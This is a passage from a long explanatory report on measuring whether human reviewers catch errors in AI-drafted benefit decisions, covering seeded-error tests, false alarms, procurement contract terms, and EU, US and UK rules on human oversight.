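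Two reviewers could realistically share blind spots. In the hazard test where the distracted therapist approved the scans, a separate group of physicists reviewed patient plans with missing CT slices, and none noticed. The second reviewer should therefore differ from the first as much as possible. Someone from the agency with the full case file and 15 minutes per claim would be better than a colleague at the next desk with the same habits. Even then, both reviewers may miss some of the same errors, so 75 is best read as a minimum.

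Showing the second reviewer the first answer would defeat much of the purpose. *VADE* (2026) describes a system in which AI workers write analyses for finance and law, and other AI workers derive the answers again from the evidence alone. This independent work exposed 133 defects. An AI inspector given both the original analyses and the evidence found only 57% of those defects and missed 32% entirely. Most of the missed defects were serious enough that repairing them had changed the main conclusion. The comparison somewhat favours independent work because it includes only defects that independent work had found, but the result fits the evidence of automation bias in people.

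The reviewers' lists also have to be matched correctly. Two specialists may both enter "income miscounted" for claim 118204 when one means the tax refund and the other a missing payslip. If 5 of the 40 matches are false, the overlap is 35 and the estimate rises to 86. A written reason that names the item and the amount makes such mistakes less likely. When individual defects can't be matched, Gadrich and Katriel's method uses only how closely the two inspectors' counts rise and fall together from item to item, but it needs a larger sample for the same precision.

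Two reviewers give only a rough estimate. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four as the minimum number of reviewers for a suitable estimate in software inspections. The contractor has eight specialists, so it could have four of them review a small sample once or twice a year.

### False alarms

A specialist who rejected every draft would have a detection rate of 100%. A test therefore also has to measure false alarms, meaning correct drafts that a reviewer wrongly changes or rejects.

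In Court and colleagues' study of radiotherapy plans, the three physicists who checked margins caught every wrong one, but they also flagged 14, 11 and 6 of the 16 plans whose margins were correct. A test that counted only catches would have given them full marks despite these false alarms. Measuring a three-dimensional margin by hand is difficult, and the physicists seem to have flagged plans without being able to tell good margins from bad.

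Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability to tell errors from correct drafts from their willingness to raise an alarm. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people who work with AI, sets out the two formulas, in which H is the share of errors caught and F is the share of correct items wrongly changed:

- sensitivity: d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)
- criterion: c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

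Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 0.67 and 2% becomes −2.05. A higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling errors from correct outputs, and a higher c means the reviewer wants more evidence before objecting.

Here are two invented specialists, with the results each would produce on 20,000 drafts containing 400 errors:

| | Specialist A | Specialist B |
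|---|---|---|
| Share of errors caught | 75% | 90% |
| Share of correct drafts wrongly changed | 2% | 7.4% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.73 | 2.73 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Errors caught | 300 | 360 |
| Correct drafts wrongly changed | 392 | 1,450 |

B has a higher detection rate than A but is no better at telling faulty drafts from correct ones. B flags drafts more readily, and so catches 60 more errors but also makes 1,058 more wrong changes. Even A, who rarely raises a false alarm, wrongly changes more drafts than A rightly corrects, because there are 49 correct drafts for every faulty one.

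The contractor's choice of specialist should depend on what happens after an objection. If a colleague then reviews the draft, B's extra false alarms take up some working time, and B may be the better choice. If the specialist's change goes straight to the claimant, B would do more harm than good unless the missed errors were much worse than the wrong changes.

Overall accuracy doesn't show any of this. A specialist who approves all 20,000 drafts unread is right 98% of the time, while A is right 97.5%. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly argues that studies of AI assistance often measure accuracy or agreement with the AI system and overlook changes in how much evidence people require before they decide.

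To measure false alarms, the tester has to include drafts that experts have confirmed as correct. Some of these should look wrong, such as a draft that rightly leaves a €400 deposit out of the claimant's income because it was a tax refund. Ordinary drafts are a poor substitute because nobody knows for certain which are correct. Buser and colleagues could not calculate false-alarm rates because the airport's system recorded only the total number of ordinary bags the screeners rejected, and many of those rejections were for things like oversized bottles of liquid.

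### When experts disagree about the answer

Every figure so far depends on knowing which drafts are wrong. Experts often disagree about this, even on fairly technical questions. In *RadCLARE*, a study of software for finding errors in radiology reports, two radiologists marked the errors in 1,000 reports. Their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 0 means two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 means they always agree.

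Raw agreement can make such a result look better than it is. Suppose two benefits experts each judge 100 of 1,000 drafts to be wrong, and 80 of those drafts are the same. They agree on 960 drafts, or 96%. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, because both experts call most drafts correct, so kappa is (96 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or 0.78. Of the 120 drafts that at least one expert considers wrong, they disagree on 40, or a third.

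For a seeded test, the contractor could have three experts judge every case separately beforehand and keep only the cases on which they agree. This makes the score easy to defend, but it also makes the test less demanding, because the cases experts disagree on are likely to be the ones specialists find hard. It would be better to keep the disputed cases and report them separately. If reviewers catch 150 of 200 seeded errors, and 10 of the 50 they miss are disputed, the detection rate is 150 out of 190, or 79%, with 10 cases unresolved.

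Some cases have no right answer. For example, the benefit rules may leave it to judgement whether two people who share a flat and split the rent form one household. A test can't score the specialist's conclusion in such a case, but it can check whether the specialist noticed the question, looked at the relevant documents and referred the case to whoever has authority to settle it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* similarly counts it as a false alarm when people refuse or cancel something that no written rule forbids, and says they should raise the matter with the person whose decision it is.

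### Checklists, tests and their cost

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares such tests with a cheaper alternative, a checklist. The EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. With a checklist, an auditor could check whether the overseers know about automation bias, whether they have had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. With a test, someone could watch the overseers at work for a set period and measure whether they detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly.

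Langer and colleagues see problems with both checklists and tests. Checklists are quick, but an organisation can tick every box even if its oversight doesn't work, and there is no natural limit to a list's length or detail. Tests provide real evidence, but they need time and people trained in psychology or a related field. Their results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and it is unclear how often to repeat them. Some legal aims are also hard to test by any method. Fairness, for example, has several definitions, and no system can satisfy them all at once. Theirs is a position paper, with no data on how either approach performs.

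They suggest combining the two, for instance by adding a test when the checklist results are unclear. But a weak deployment may produce clear results, and then no test would be added. The physicians in the Pakistani trial would have passed the item on training, but they still did worse when the advice contained errors. A checklist is more useful for failing a deployment than for passing it. There is no need to seed 200 errors to test a review in which specialists have no power to reject a draft, but a deployment that meets every item on the checklist still needs the test.

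The objection that testing takes too much time is weak for an organisation as large as the contractor. If preparing each seeded error takes half an hour, a set of 200 takes 100 hours. At their usual pace, the specialists review the set in fewer than ten hours, or 1% of their monthly working time. Later tests would take less time to prepare because the contractor could reuse part of the set.

Blind second review takes more time. At an error rate of 2%, a sample needs about 3,750 drafts to contain 75 errors. Reviewing them again at 15 minutes each would take 938 hours, nearly all the team's time for a month. Spread over a year, it would take about 78 hours a month, or 8% of the team's time. That is a lot of time, but blind second review is the only one of these methods that tests the specialists on the AI system's real errors.

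The objection is much stronger for small deployers. An office that makes 200 AI-assisted decisions a month would double its workload by adding 200 seeded errors in a month, and if it spread them over a year, the model would probably change before the test was finished. The provider could help by preparing one set of cases for all its customers, as long as each customer ran the test with its own staff. A small office also needs less precision. If its reviewers catch 15 of 20 seeded errors, the interval for their detection rate is about 51% to 91%, and if they catch 5, it is about 9% to 49%. Twenty seeded errors are therefore just enough to distinguish a detection rate of 75% from one of 25%. Override records can't distinguish the two, however many the office collects.

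## What a buyer should ask for and put in the contract

The agency can most easily get a detection test before it signs, while several suppliers are still competing for the work. After that, it can insist only on what the contract requires, so each important question in the tender (the document that invites suppliers to bid) needs a matching contract term. Otherwise a supplier can describe an excellent test in its bid and never run it again.

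### Who employs the reviewers

A bid that offers "human review" may leave unclear whose staff will do it. In the running example, the agency buys review from a contractor whose specialists check drafts from another company's software. It could instead license the software and have its own staff check the drafts, or buy finished decisions from the software company, whose employees have already checked them.

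| Who reviews | Main risk | What the agency needs |
|---|---|---|
| The software company | Every override it records is a fault in its own product | Cases that the agency picks, and a seeded test that the agency runs |
| The agency's own staff | The bid describes how other people used the software | A trial with its own staff, and software that lets them see the evidence and reject a draft |
| A separate contractor | Payment per letter rewards speed, and the contractor doesn't control the software | Staffing figures, and matching terms in the contractor's agreement with the software company |

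No supplier can sensibly promise a detection rate for staff it doesn't manage. If the agency does its own reviewing, it can hold the supplier to the error rate of the drafts, the contents of the screen and the quality of the logs. The agency is responsible for the rest. It should budget for the reviewers' hours before it compares prices, because a cheap licence may be poor value if each draft takes ten minutes to check.

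### Why another customer's record may not transfer

Suppose a bidder presents results showing that its specialists caught 87% of seeded errors at a pension fund. Even if the test was fair and the records are complete, the same specialists could do much worse on the agency's claims.

In the earlier seeded test, reviewers detected 95% of the errors visible in the draft, 78% of the middle group, and 30% of those visible only in a document the draft didn't mention. If the pension fund's errors divide 70%, 25% and 5% among those groups, the overall detection rate is about 87%. If the agency's divide 20%, 40% and 40%, it is 62%. The specialists at both are equally skilled, but a larger share of the agency's errors are hard to find.

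The workload, benefit rules, software configuration and managers may differ too. The agency should ask the bidder for results broken down by type of error, then apply them to its own mix of errors, as above. If the bidder has only a total, the agency can't make this adjustment.

Some of the information in another customer's record is still relevant to the agency. A bidder that has run seeded tests before knows how to run one. If it once counted letters as reviewed when nobody had checked them, the agency should worry even if those letters concerned pensions.

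### From the tender to the trial

A buyer should ask how many decisions the bidder issued in its last full month, how many of them a person approved first, and how many hours those people spent on review. If the buyer only asks "Does a person check every decision?", a company that spends one second on each case and one that spends fifteen minutes would both answer "yes". Other important questions should also require more than a "yes".

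| Stage | What to request | What the agency can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tender | Which decisions the record covers and what it excludes; detection and false-alarm results; reviewers' qualifications and hours; model versions; incidents in the past two years | Run the capacity check and discard results from a different system |
| Shortlist | 100 complete review records, chosen by the agency from a full list of case numbers | Compare the records with the case files |
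| Trial | Each bidder's decisions on the same set of the agency's old claims, some with seeded errors | Compare the bidders directly |
| Each month of the contract | A record for every letter, hours worked, changes to the system, incidents and appeals | Match the records to the mailing house's list and look for warning signs |
| Renewal | Test results for each model version, and a full export of the records | Decide whether to stay, renegotiate or leave |

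A certificate such as AIUC-1 may cover some of the tender questions about the software, but the agency still needs results for the people who will do this particular work.

The incident history should include how each problem was found. If claimants found nine of ten errors and reviewers found one, that split is more informative than the total. A bidder that lists no incidents may be very good, or it may have no way to find them.

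The agency has to choose the raw samples itself, because a bidder would send its best work. A sample of 100 letters is enough to check whether the notes match the evidence and whether specialists opened the files, but it is far too small to show that few errors get past review. Even if 100 random letters contain no errors, the true error rate could be almost 3% (the upper 95% confidence limit), or about 590 wrong letters a month.

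A trial on the agency's own claims is the best evidence available before signing. Bidders may assign their strongest reviewers to the trial, so the contract should require later reviewers to have the same qualifications and spend the same time on each case. The agency should also repeat the trial once the service is running.

### Comparing two suppliers

Two suppliers bid for the 20,000 monthly drafts, of which the AI system gets 400 wrong. Supplier A has a person review every draft but has never measured what share of the errors its reviewers catch. Supplier B reviews only the riskiest 20% of drafts, which contain 80% of the errors, and its reviewers catch 90% of those errors.

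B's reviewers catch 288 of the 320 errors in the drafts they review and miss 32. Another 80 errors are in drafts that nobody reviews, so 112 escape in total. B's overall detection rate is therefore 288 out of 400, or 72%, though its sales staff would probably quote the 90% rate for reviewed drafts.

A could have anywhere from 0 to 400 escaped errors. It does better than B only if its reviewers catch more than 72% of errors, which is possible but not easy. In three of the studies described earlier, physicists checking radiotherapy plans caught between 55% and 67% of errors, although radiologists checking reports did better. If each supplier has 960 hours of review time a month, A's reviewers have 2.88 minutes per draft and B's have 14.4.

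A tender that gives points for "100% human review" would favour A without any evidence that fewer wrong letters go out. The agency should score the expected number of escaped errors instead, and ask A to take a seeded test. If A did as well as the specialists in the earlier test, between 76 and 128 errors would escape. B's figure of 112 falls inside that range, so the test would not show which supplier lets fewer errors through. The agency could then reasonably award the contract based on price, false alarms and the harm done by each kind of error.

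The agency also has to check B's figures, because the total depends heavily on them:

| If this is true of B | Errors caught | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|
| B's figures are right | 288 | 112 |
| The riskiest 20% contain only 60% of the errors | 216 | 184 |
| Reviewers catch 75% of the errors they see | 240 | 160 |
| Both problems occur | 180 | 220 |

The 60% case is a serious possibility, because B's software ranks the drafts by risk and Yorke's experiment showed how much a small change in configuration can affect such a ranking. To check the ranking, the agency would have experts re-decide a random sample of the 16,000 drafts that B doesn't review. If B is right, 0.5% of them are wrong, so a sample of 600 should contain about three errors. Re-deciding it would take 150 hours at 15 minutes per draft. Finding three errors would give a 95% interval of roughly 17 to 230 errors among the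 unreviewed drafts. One sample could expose a very bad ranking, but the agency would need to add new samples every month to confirm that the ranking is good.

If A refuses the test and B's figures pass these checks, the agency should choose B, unless the law requires a person to consider every decision. A's refusal leaves the agency with no reason to believe that A catches more than 72%, though it doesn't prove that A's review is poor. The legal exception matters because, under B, no person would consider the decisions on 16,000 claimants a month.

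### Terms the agency can enforce

Many contract terms about review are so vague that a supplier could hardly break them. The periods in the table below are examples for an agency to adapt.

| Subject | Hard to enforce | Easier to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Access to logs | The supplier provides logs on reasonable request | By the fifth working day of each month, the supplier delivers a review record for every letter, with a statement of anything it excluded |
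| Audit | The agency may audit the supplier once a year | The agency or its auditor may choose cases, seed errors and interview reviewers without their managers |
| Changes | The supplier gives notice of significant changes | The supplier gives 30 days' notice before changing the model, its instructions, the escalation rule or the number of reviewers, and lets the agency test the new version |
| Retention | The supplier keeps records as the law requires | The supplier keeps screen images until the appeal deadline has passed, keeps the main fields for six years, and hands over both if the contract ends |
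| Lapses | The supplier makes every effort to restore review | The supplier reports a lapse within one working day, reviews the affected letters at its own cost and receives no payment for letters sent unreviewed |

The supplier's notice of changes has to cover staffing as well as software, because cutting the review team from eight specialists to five changes the safeguard as much as installing a new model does.

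A minimum detection rate in a contract should allow for chance variation in test results. If the contract requires 75% and the team's true rate is exactly 75%, the team will fall short in nearly half of all tests with 200 seeded errors. If only a result below 70% counts as a failure, the same team will fail about one test in twenty. A failed test should lead to a second test and a plan for improvement before the agency considers termination. The contract should also cap false alarms, or the supplier could pass by telling its specialists to reject anything doubtful.

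The agency needs a practical way to stop using the AI system. If it suspended the software after a serious fault, the eight specialists would have to decide claims from scratch. At 15 minutes each, they could decide 3,840 a month, and more than 16,000 claimants would have to wait. That backlog would make the agency reluctant to suspend the system. The contract should therefore let the agency return to the previous model version at short notice, and should say which claims come first if that isn't possible.

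Finally, the contractor needs matching rights against the software company. If the contractor promises the agency 30 days' notice of a new model but learns of the change only on the day it happens, the agency can claim a breach but will have had no time to test the model.

### The US position

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda that set general AI policy for US federal agencies. M-25-21, on using AI, applies extra requirements to "high-impact" systems, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The requirements include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, operator training, human oversight and a way to appeal. M-25-22, on buying AI, directs agencies to negotiate terms such as data use, portability and performance monitoring. Neither memorandum sets a minimum detection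 rate for reviewers.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, provides more detailed wording in its clause GSAR 552.239-7001. GSA released a first version in March 2026, revised it heavily in June, and then issued the final text as a class deviation, which allows it to use the clause before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. The rulemaking will include another round of public comments, so the wording may change again.

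According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, the clause applies when the government buys a large language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and the model receives or produces government data. It doesn't apply to a contractor's purely internal use of AI. Contractors must report a material violation within 72 hours.

The human-oversight term began in GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which required the contractor to provide "a means for the Government to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". A system that reasoned in steps, retrieved documents or acted as an agent had to summarise its steps, explain why it sent a task to a particular model, and link to its sources. The summary had to be accessible through the output, the audit trail and, where applicable,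 the user's screen. The June draft kept the requirement for oversight and an auditable summary, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). GSA made many changes after June, so a buyer who wants to copy the term should take it from the October text.

This wording would help a specialist check a draft, but it doesn't require anyone to show that specialists catch errors. A buyer should also ask for the log of the model's actions, because the model's own summary may be incomplete.

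The documentation term in the March draft had a similar gap. It required the contractor to provide, on request, "existing commercial documentation" that covered, among other things, the system's decision-making, known limitations and performance. Supplier A has never tested its reviewers, so it would have no existing results to provide. A buyer who wants a detection test has to require the supplier to run one.

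Two of the draft's data-protection terms could hinder human review. The first called for "eyes off" handling, under which people could look at government data only where strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident, with each access logged and justified. A supplier whose service includes human review would want the contract to state that the reviewers' access is necessary. The second required the contractor to delete all government data at the end of the contract, unless the government directed otherwise in writing. The March draft counted logs as government data, so an agency that forgot to export its review records could lose them just as claimants began to appeal. The draft's 90-day minimum for keeping logs applied only after a security incident. The June draft kept the limits on human access, the deletion duty and the 90-day rule.

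The final clause is stronger on changes and testing. Will reports that the contractor has seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes outputs less accurate. The government may run automated assessments of the model and suspend its use at any time. If it terminates a contract for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the affected order.

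Seven days is a long time in a high-volume service, as the benefits contractor would send about 4,700 letters in that time. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) recommends that private buyers copy GSA's combination of notice, access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer, but recognises that private buyers may lack GSA's bargaining power. The March draft required the contractor to make a reasonable effort to provide the old and new models side by side for 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one.

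Thirty days is enough time to repeat an existing seeded test, which takes the specialists less than ten hours, but not to build a new one from the new model's mistakes. At an error rate of 2%, finding 50 mistakes would mean checking about 2,500 drafts, which would take 625 hours. The agency should therefore run the old test before the change and a new one a few months later. It also needs an explicit right to test the reviewers, because an automated assessment of the model does not test them.

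### The EU and UK alternatives

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI procurement, last updated in March 2025, are voluntary terms that a public buyer can attach to its main contract. They come in a full version for systems the EU AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter version for other systems. The full version follows the Act's requirements on logging, documentation and human oversight, and gives the buyer a right to audit.

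For the benefits agency, these clauses are a better starting point than GSA's, which mainly protect government data. The EU text requires a system that people can oversee effectively, in proportion to its risks, and leaves the parties to set out the oversight measures in an annex. A buyer that leaves the annex vague gets little more than a well-designed way to override the system. The agency could use the annex to specify the seeded test, the time per case and the reviewers' qualifications.

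The UK government relies more on guidance. Its 2025 AI Playbook asks departments to keep meaningful human control at the right stages and to involve their commercial teams from the start. The UK's 2026 toolkit on AI risk in the public sector can help a buyer work out what might go wrong, but a supplier has to deliver only what the contract contains, so the buyer would still need to turn each risk into a contract term. For example, "reviewers may trust the system too much" could become a requirement for a seeded test twice a year.

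### Confidentiality

Suppliers have good reasons to keep some things secret, including their instructions to the model, their security arrangements and other customers' files. GSA partly accepted this. Its June draft added an exception for trade secrets to the documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

But little of what the agency needs is a trade secret. A seeded test shows how many errors the specialists caught without revealing how the model works. The number of reviewers, their hours and qualifications may be commercially sensitive, but the agency can agree not to publish them. The review records for the agency's own claims contain its own claimants' data. The bidder could remove personal details from other customers' records, or let an independent auditor inspect the originals and report the results. If a bidder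 offers none of these options, the agency should treat the bidder's detection rate as unknown, whatever the reason for secrecy.

The agency should also keep the errors in the seeded test secret, because the result is worthless if the supplier learns which they are. GSA's drafts likewise let the government withhold its benchmarks for testing the model from contractors. Pullin and colleagues note one exception in the June draft, which required disclosure if the government relied on a finding of biased AI to take action against a contractor. A benefits contract should similarly let a supplier that faces a financial penalty see the errors it missed. The agency can then remove those errors from the test.

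### The cost to small suppliers

The agency should prepare one set of 200 seeded errors and use it for every bidder, which is fairer and takes less time overall than having each bidder prepare its own. Preparing a set takes about 100 hours, whatever the supplier's size. That is less than 1% of the annual review hours of a team of eight, but 7% of a single specialist's. If five bidders each prepared a set, they would spend 500 hours in total, and the agency couldn't compare the results.

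Small suppliers also have little influence over the companies that make the models. BSA, a software industry group, objected that GSA's June draft didn't recognise that contractors can't "flow up" requirements to model developers. This is a good objection, since a ten-person company can't make a large AI developer accept an audit that a benefits agency wants. GSA partly addressed the criticism in the final clause, which passes the requirements down only to subcontractors that handle government data and requires the main contractor to use "best efforts" in vetting them. Some suppliers are still worried. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), the Alliance for Digital Innovation welcomes many improvements but warns that parts of the clause could make it harder for technology companies to take part in the public sector.

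The agency can reduce the burden without giving up the evidence it needs. For a small contract with a small supplier, it could accept a test with 20 seeded errors, which is enough to tell a good team from a very poor one. It could drop the demand to audit the model developer and rely on logs the supplier can export and the agency's own tests of the drafts. It could also phase in the more expensive terms, as PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, asked GSA to do. But the agency should still insist on a record for every decision, notice of changes and a report of every lapse. A supplier that can't afford these has no way to tell whether its review is working, and the errors would harm claimants.

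### Renewal

By renewal, the agency has its own evidence and no longer has to rely on the pension fund's. It should look at the detection rate for each model version and type of error, the wrong letters that claimants found before the supplier did, and how the supplier behaved when review lapsed. A supplier that promptly reported the two-hour logging failure and rechecked the 320 affected letters may deserve more trust than one that reported no lapses but has several unexplained gaps in its records.

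If the existing supplier's renewal offer includes a new model, or 30,000 drafts for the price of 20,000, the old detection rate was measured on a different service. The agency should then repeat the trial and invite a competitor to take part. It needs to do this while it still has time to leave, because with only a few weeks left on the old contract, it may have to accept the new terms whatever the results.

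## What regulators require and how they examine it

Regulators depend mostly on the evidence that the law makes organisations keep, while buyers can ask for any evidence they are willing to pay for. In late 2026, the main laws require logs and competent reviewers, or set a test of whether a person had a real part in the decision. They rarely require anyone to measure how many errors the reviewers catch.

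### Logs and oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and public administration. The benefits system would almost certainly be one, because the Act's list covers systems that assess people's eligibility for public benefits on an authority's behalf. Four articles matter most for human review:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | In the benefits example |
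|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | A system that can log events automatically throughout its life | The drafting software can log each draft |
| 14 | Provider | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively, override it and stop it | A specialist can make sense of a draft and reject it |
| 19 | Provider | Keeping the automatic logs it controls for at least six months | The software company keeps the logs on its own servers |
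| 26 | Deployer | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support; keeping the automatic logs it controls for at least six months | The contractor appoints suitable specialists and keeps the logs it holds |

According to the text that the European Commission publishes, Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs to cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that help the provider and deployer monitor the system. It requires a record of who verified the results only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must also include the start and end of each use, the database, and the input that led to a match.

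The European Commission's *Article 14* prohibits acting on a biometric identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

The benefits software could therefore satisfy the express wording of Article 12 without a field identifying Specialist 07 as the approver. A regulator could argue that the approver's identity is relevant to monitoring the system. The software company would reply that the legislators explicitly required reviewers to be identified where they wanted that.

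The duty to keep logs may also leave out much of the review record. The European Commission's *Article 26* applies to logs that the AI system generates automatically. If the specialists enter their decisions and reasons in the contractor's own case-management software, the contractor could argue that those entries are not logs of the AI system, so Article 26 doesn't require it to keep them. Logs must be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Six months would be hard to defend for a benefit that claimants have a year to appeal.

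Neither oversight article requires proof that the specialists catch errors. Article 14 covers whether the provider's design makes effective oversight possible, and Article 26 covers whom the deployer appoints and how it supports them. A contractor whose qualified specialists catch only 25% of errors might comply with both. It would be less likely to comply with Article 26 if the specialists lacked time, because people who have to check a complex claim in two minutes don't have "the necessary support".

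A regulator has clearer powers over the provider than over the deployer. Article 21, in the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), requires a provider to answer a reasoned request with the documents that demonstrate compliance and access to the logs it controls. Deployers have a general duty to cooperate. They must also suspend a system and tell the authorities if they have reason to think using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Suspension would leave the contractor with a large backlog, so its managers would have a strong incentive to overlook signs of such a risk.

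Some official guidance goes further than the Act. A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) recommends that high-risk systems include a "forced error mode" to test whether their users trust them too much. This is in effect a seeded-error test built by the provider, so an office that makes 200 decisions a month could run it without developing its own tools.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

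None of these four articles applies to high-risk systems yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), it moved the start date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include benefits and hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

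The Omnibus postponed the duties but left the wording of Articles 12, 14 and 19 unchanged. It also softened a separate duty on AI literacy, so organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee a sufficient level of it. Lewis Silkin points out that the Omnibus kept the stricter rule on the competence and training of people who oversee high-risk systems.

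Older systems may have even longer to comply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that a listed system already on the market before 2 December 2027 must meet the high-risk requirements only if it is substantially modified afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. If the software company sells its current version before the deadline and doesn't substantially modify it, the benefits service could use it until August 2030 without having to meet Article 12.

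A regulator needs an old system's version history to decide whether the system has changed enough to lose its exemption. Article 12 logs are meant partly to reveal substantial modifications, but an exempt system doesn't have to produce those logs. An agency that wants the history before 2030 should get it through the contract.

One reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was that the technical standards were late. Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. Three standards are relevant to review records:

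- ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging in AI systems. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, lists the European version as a final draft. An earlier draft came out in December 2025.
- prEN 18229-1 covers logging under the Act. The European standards bodies put it out for comment in May 2026 as CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with a warning that it is not yet a European Standard.
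- prEN 18229-3 covers transparency and human oversight. It too is a draft. The Serbian standards institute approved a project to adopt it on 11 March 2026, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

A contractor shouldn't wait for the logging standard to settle what to record about its specialists, because the table of contents in the standard's May draft lists "Natural persons involved in review" only under remote biometric identification, as in Article 12.

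### When review counts under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that can show real human review doesn't need an exception.

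On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered what "real" means, in a case about four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber argued that software first looked for signs of fraud, using dozens of rules, and two members of its risk team then made the decision. Internal protocols required these employees to analyse other facts as well as the software's findings. The team worked in Kraków and had no personal contact with most of the drivers.

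The appeal court held that Uber's decisions about three of the drivers were solely automated and broke Article 22. It found that Uber had not shown that its employees' work was much more than "a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Fountain Court Chambers, 2023), reversing the lower court on this point. The fourth driver lost on the same issue because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which made it plausible enough that a person had really intervened.

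Uber lost because it could not explain how the Kraków team had influenced the outcome, though the court did not find that the team had done nothing. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver before deciding whether to make a temporary block permanent. Written protocols were not enough because they described only what employees were supposed to do.

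A record like the one for claim 118204 could fill that gap, because it shows which evidence the specialist opened and why they changed the result. Twenty thousand entries reading "approved" would be much weaker evidence, because they would show that a person was present but not that the person influenced the results. Evidence other than interviews is also acceptable, but a phone call to a claimant about a doubtful payment would be worth recording.

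The ruling is also relevant to the earlier comparison between two suppliers. Supplier B's reviewers see only the riskiest 20% of drafts, so the other 16,000 decisions a month are solely automated. The agency would need either a law that authorises those decisions, with safeguards for claimants, or each claimant's explicit consent, no matter how few errors B lets through. The 60 letters that reached the mailing house within five seconds have the same problem. It is less clear whether letters that a specialist approved without opening the evidence count as solely automated. The Uber ruling suggests that a court would look at what the specialist contributed to each decision.

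This was one court's decision on the facts of four cases, and courts in other countries don't have to follow it. The court also rejected trade secrets as a reason to withhold all information about how the decisions were made. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had failed to provide the information and ordered it to pay €584,000, according to the drivers' union ADCU, plus €4,000 for each further day. In a newer collective claim, published by the Dutch judiciary (Rechtspraak), a foundation alleges that Uber also breaks Article 22 by setting drivers' pay and allocating rides with no human involvement.

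### The UK toolkit

UK law now treats a decision as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, gives practical advice on making human involvement meaningful in *Human review*, part of its toolkit for organisations that use AI. The toolkit is guidance, and it separates "ways to meet our expectations" from "options to consider".

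The ICO expects organisations to log every override, with reasons. It also expects a log of reviewers' decisions in general, including what they considered before deciding. The second log is more useful because it covers approvals as well as overrides. The toolkit doesn't specify how much detail to include, so the mix of codes and written reasons suggested earlier should be acceptable.

Reviewers should have suitable qualifications, adequate training and a manageable caseload. The ICO does not specify a number for the caseload, but an examiner could use the capacity check. The contractor fails that check once other duties take up a fifth of its specialists' time.

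The ICO also expects reviewers to be independent and able to influence senior decisions, and their job descriptions and the organisation's structure should include reporting lines that support this. This expectation would be hard to meet if specialists report to the manager responsible for clearing the queue. An examiner who read only job descriptions would have missed something like Cigna's "productivity dashboard", so it makes sense to ask for performance targets and staff appraisals too.

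An organisation that outsources review should check that the reviews happen at the right stage and as instructed. In the benefits example, the agency would be responsible for this. The ICO also expects providers and deployers to keep their review processes separate, and to have a way of re-reviewing decisions if, for example, one reviewer turns out to be "rogue". The contractor could do this only if its records identified each reviewer, because it would need to find every claim the rogue reviewer had decided.

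The toolkit is weakest on testing. The ICO expects a written plan with a sampling method, a sample size, a target accuracy and a tolerance for errors, and wants senior managers to see the results. These requirements mainly concern errors in the AI system's output. The item aimed directly at whether reviewers' input is meaningful, "mystery shopping", is optional. The toolkit describes it in one rather unclear sentence about giving deliberately misleading information "if the human disagrees with the AI". The most sensible version would be to show reviewers a misleading output and see whether they disagree with it.

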